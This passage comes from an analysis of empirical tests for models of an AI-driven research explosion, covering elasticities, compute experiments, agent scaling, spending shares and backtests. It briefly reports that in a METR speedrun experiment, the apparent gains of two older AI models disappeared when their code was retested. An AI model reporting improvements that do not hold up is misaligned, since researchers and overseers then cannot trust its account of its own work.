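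The question about doubling both inputs might be more useful, because the answer doesn't depend on the elasticity. Progress should be $2^{\lambda}$ times as fast, which is 1.5 times with Davidson and Houlden's $\lambda$ of 0.6 and 2.6 times with the 1.4 that Ho and Whitfill's estimates imply. Even rough answers would help settle which $\lambda$ is right.

Experiments that randomise compute budgets can be biased in either direction. A team with few chips can copy what better-equipped teams discover, which makes compute look less important than it is. A short trial has the opposite bias, because the team has no time to develop methods that suit its smaller budget.

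Staff may also find compute elsewhere, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. The company restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of model, for security reasons. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59%, but allocation to other models rose by 17% and made up for about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Because the restriction mostly moved compute between projects, it is weak evidence of how research would fare with fewer chips.

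### Small experiments and better data

Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling studies, in which researchers take improvements that work in small training runs and test them in larger and larger ones. If most improvements carry over, researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold back an explosion much less. If most don't carry over, large experiments are essential. The largest run is the hardest part of the test because only a few companies can afford it.

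An experiment at Anthropic shows why the test matters. AI agents worked on an open problem in safety research, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the possible gain in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. Judged only by research speed at small scale, the experiment would have been an enormous success. This is only one case, and the agents' task was probably easier because people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

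Their third proposal is to find out how much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, in all four combinations. Suppose these runs need the following amounts of compute to reach the same performance:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms | 100 | 25 |
| New algorithms | 40 | 10 |

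Better data then accounts for a fourfold gain and better algorithms for a 2.5-fold gain. Returns to research are measured on a logarithmic scale, where data provides 60% of the tenfold total. If AI researchers could improve only the algorithms, returns of 1.2 would drop to about 0.5, and progress would slow down.

The experiment would show how much data has mattered, but not whether AI can keep supplying better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text for a model's main training run probably gives a one-time gain. They are more optimistic about data for later training, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring, which AI might help to produce.

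### Sending more agents at the same problem

If a company keeps adding agents to one problem, the apple-picking model predicts that the gains soon stop, while the usual equations predict that they shrink but continue.

METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then started six agents from a record set in March 2026 and looked for each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have achieved as much as the agent. After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay people for an improvement of a little over 1%.

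The apparent gains of the two older AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested their final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The apple-picking model predicts roughly this pattern, including better results from newer AI models.

Other models can produce a similar curve. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, ten times as many agents speed up progress only fourfold because they duplicate each other's work. If compute and thinking are complements and compute is fixed, the gains from extra agents also level off. To rule out a compute shortage, researchers would have to increase experiment compute in step with the number of agents. METR's agents had constant access to four machines, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a shortage of compute is not an obvious reason for the plateau. But there were few runs, all of them short, and the agents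 may have used their experiments badly.

A sharper test would start two agents from equally good code with different histories. In the earlier example, agents can reach half of the possible improvements and find them four times as fast as people do for the same money. Suppose people improve one copy of a program and agents improve another, each until 68% of the possible improvements remain. A fresh agent with a budget of 0.25 then finds 22% of all the possible improvements in the copy people worked on, but only 12% in the copy agents worked on, because the earlier agents already found most of those that agents can reach. An equation that describes knowledge with a single number predicts the same result for both copies.

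The test would need a problem that the AI's developer hasn't used for training, and companies don't say which problems they have used. It also wouldn't measure what people and agents can achieve together, which might be more than either can achieve alone.

### Where the research money goes

Researchers can use spending records to test the compute-labour elasticity without an experiment. When thinking gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if thinking and experiments are complements and rises if they are substitutes. For example, if thinking and experiments each take half of the budget and thinking becomes ten times cheaper, its share falls to 24% at an elasticity of 0.5, stays at 50% at an elasticity of 1, and rises to 91% at an elasticity of 2. These predictions are much further apart than the predictions for halving a team's compute.

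The test requires dividing spending in an unusual way. Compute that runs AI researchers counts as thinking, along with salaries, while compute that tests ideas counts as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This implies only that the share started below 1%, so it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

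Spending per person has also jumped. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR used for skilled contributors, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so agents would make up a third of the combined cost of researcher and agents. OpenAI values this use at customer prices, which are probably higher than its own costs. But a tenth of its research staff use more than $7,000 worth a day, so the average is probably well above the median.

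This looks like evidence that AI can easily replace other inputs, but there is another explanation. In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory, machines do a share $s$ of the research tasks at a cost $c$ times lower than people would. His formula for their share of spending can be written as

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,c^{\,1-\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the task elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and machines a hundred times cheaper, their share of spending is 9% if they do half of the tasks and 47% if they do 90%. So spending on AI can rise steeply even when tasks are strong complements, provided that AI keeps taking over new ones. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because staff got access to a better model, which would fit this explanation.

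A cleaner version of the test would measure how much staff spend on an existing model after it becomes cheaper to run but no more capable. If their total spending on it rose, their other inputs would have to be substitutes for its work. Even then, the result would show what managers believe about how useful each input is. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's spending reflects its own view of this even when it doesn't choose its inputs perfectly.

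### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in national statistics. If information technology easily replaces other inputs and keeps getting cheaper, capital's share of income should rise, the capital stock should grow faster relative to output, productivity growth should speed up, and spending on information technology should take a rising share of the economy. Nordhaus concluded from his tests that the singularity was not near.

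More recent figures are consistent with this. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the cost share of machines in US private business is rising so slowly that it would take another 600 years to reach 100%, and information technology's share of income has fallen since 2000.

There is less evidence on AI itself. Federal Reserve staff found only small effects so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's forecast for TFP, but the executives may be guessing, and their firms' productivity is not the same as TFP.

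Statistics like these take a long time to reveal a moderate acceleration. Suppose annual productivity growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If AI raised the trend by half a point, the rise Jones and Tonetti expect by 2075, economists would need about 36 years of data to distinguish it from chance. A rise of three points would stand out in about a year. Official statistics could therefore quickly reveal explosive growth, but they would be little help in judging the milder forecasts until long after those forecasts have come true or failed.

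A software intelligence explosion could happen while GDP stayed close to its trend, so GDP figures can't rule one out. A rising capital share is also ambiguous. In Jones and Tonetti's model it rises when machines take over new tasks, even though the task elasticity is low, but in real economies it can also rise because companies gain more power to set prices.

### Fitting the models to the past

Forecasters can also test a model without waiting for new data, by fitting it to data up to some past date and scoring its predictions for the years since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes this approach with several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola. It fits each curve to four measures of AI capability and compares how well the curves predict the data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes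 the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A curve can predict progress well without explaining why it accelerated. A new training method could have given a one-time boost, companies could have spent more, or AI could have started to speed up its own development. To separate these explanations, forecasters would have to fit the economic models directly. They would estimate the models' exponents on data up to, say, 2023, enter the staff and compute that companies used after that, and compare the predicted progress with what happened.

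Such a test is most useful for a period when research input changed suddenly. If input doubles overnight, the idea production function predicts that the pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ and then gradually falls back as ideas get harder to find. The size of the jump would reveal $\lambda$, and the speed of the decline would reveal $\beta$. Coding agents may have caused a change of this kind in 2026, but the test needs a good estimate of how much research input they added, which Kwa's calculation shows is hard to get.

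Applying a compute-labour elasticity of 0.7 to 2012 was a simple backtest, and an informative one because the amount of compute has changed so much since then.

Even simple trends can mislead over short periods. Code merged per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If the next figure covers only the first half of the second quarter, as Kwa suggests, it would have been about 11 times the old level at the same growth rate, but it was 8 times. One miss proves little, but a forecaster who had used the trend to argue for an explosion would have needed to explain it.

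Backtests on research results are also limited because companies keep many of their discoveries secret. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked in public records for a change of pace around January 2026. By August, people were finding software security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but improvements to algorithms had not sped up dramatically. Agents may have used up the easy improvements, or AI companies may have stopped publishing the best ones.

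### Which tests separate which models

The table compares three models. "Weak links" has complementary inputs, with an elasticity of 0.5. "Software explosion" uses the equations behind most forecasts of a software explosion, with an elasticity of 1 and returns to research above 1. Apple-picking makes no prediction for several of the tests because it leaves out experiment compute and the help that AI gives to people.

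| Test | Weak links | Software explosion | Apple-picking | Models the test can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output when AI makes half of the work ten times faster | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | No prediction | Weak links and software explosion, unless researchers can measure output precisely |
| Share of time people still spend on that half | 24% | 50% | No prediction | None |
| Research output with half the compute | 67% | 71% | No prediction | Weak links and software explosion |
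| Research output with a hundredth of the compute | 2% | 10% | No prediction | None |
| Many more agents, same compute | Gains level off | Gains shrink but continue | Gains level off | Weak links and apple-picking |
| Many more agents, compute rising in step | Gains continue | Gains continue | Gains level off | Weak links and software explosion |
| A fresh agent improves code that people or agents brought to the same level | Same gain | Same gain | Almost twice the gain after people's work | Weak links and software explosion |
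| Thinking's share of spending after it becomes ten times cheaper | Falls from 50% to 24% | Stays at 50% | No prediction | None, if AI takes over no new tasks |
| GDP growth and capital's share over the next few years | Near trend | Near trend | Near trend | All three |
| Backtest on steady past progress | Fits | Fits | Fits, if new models come often | All three |
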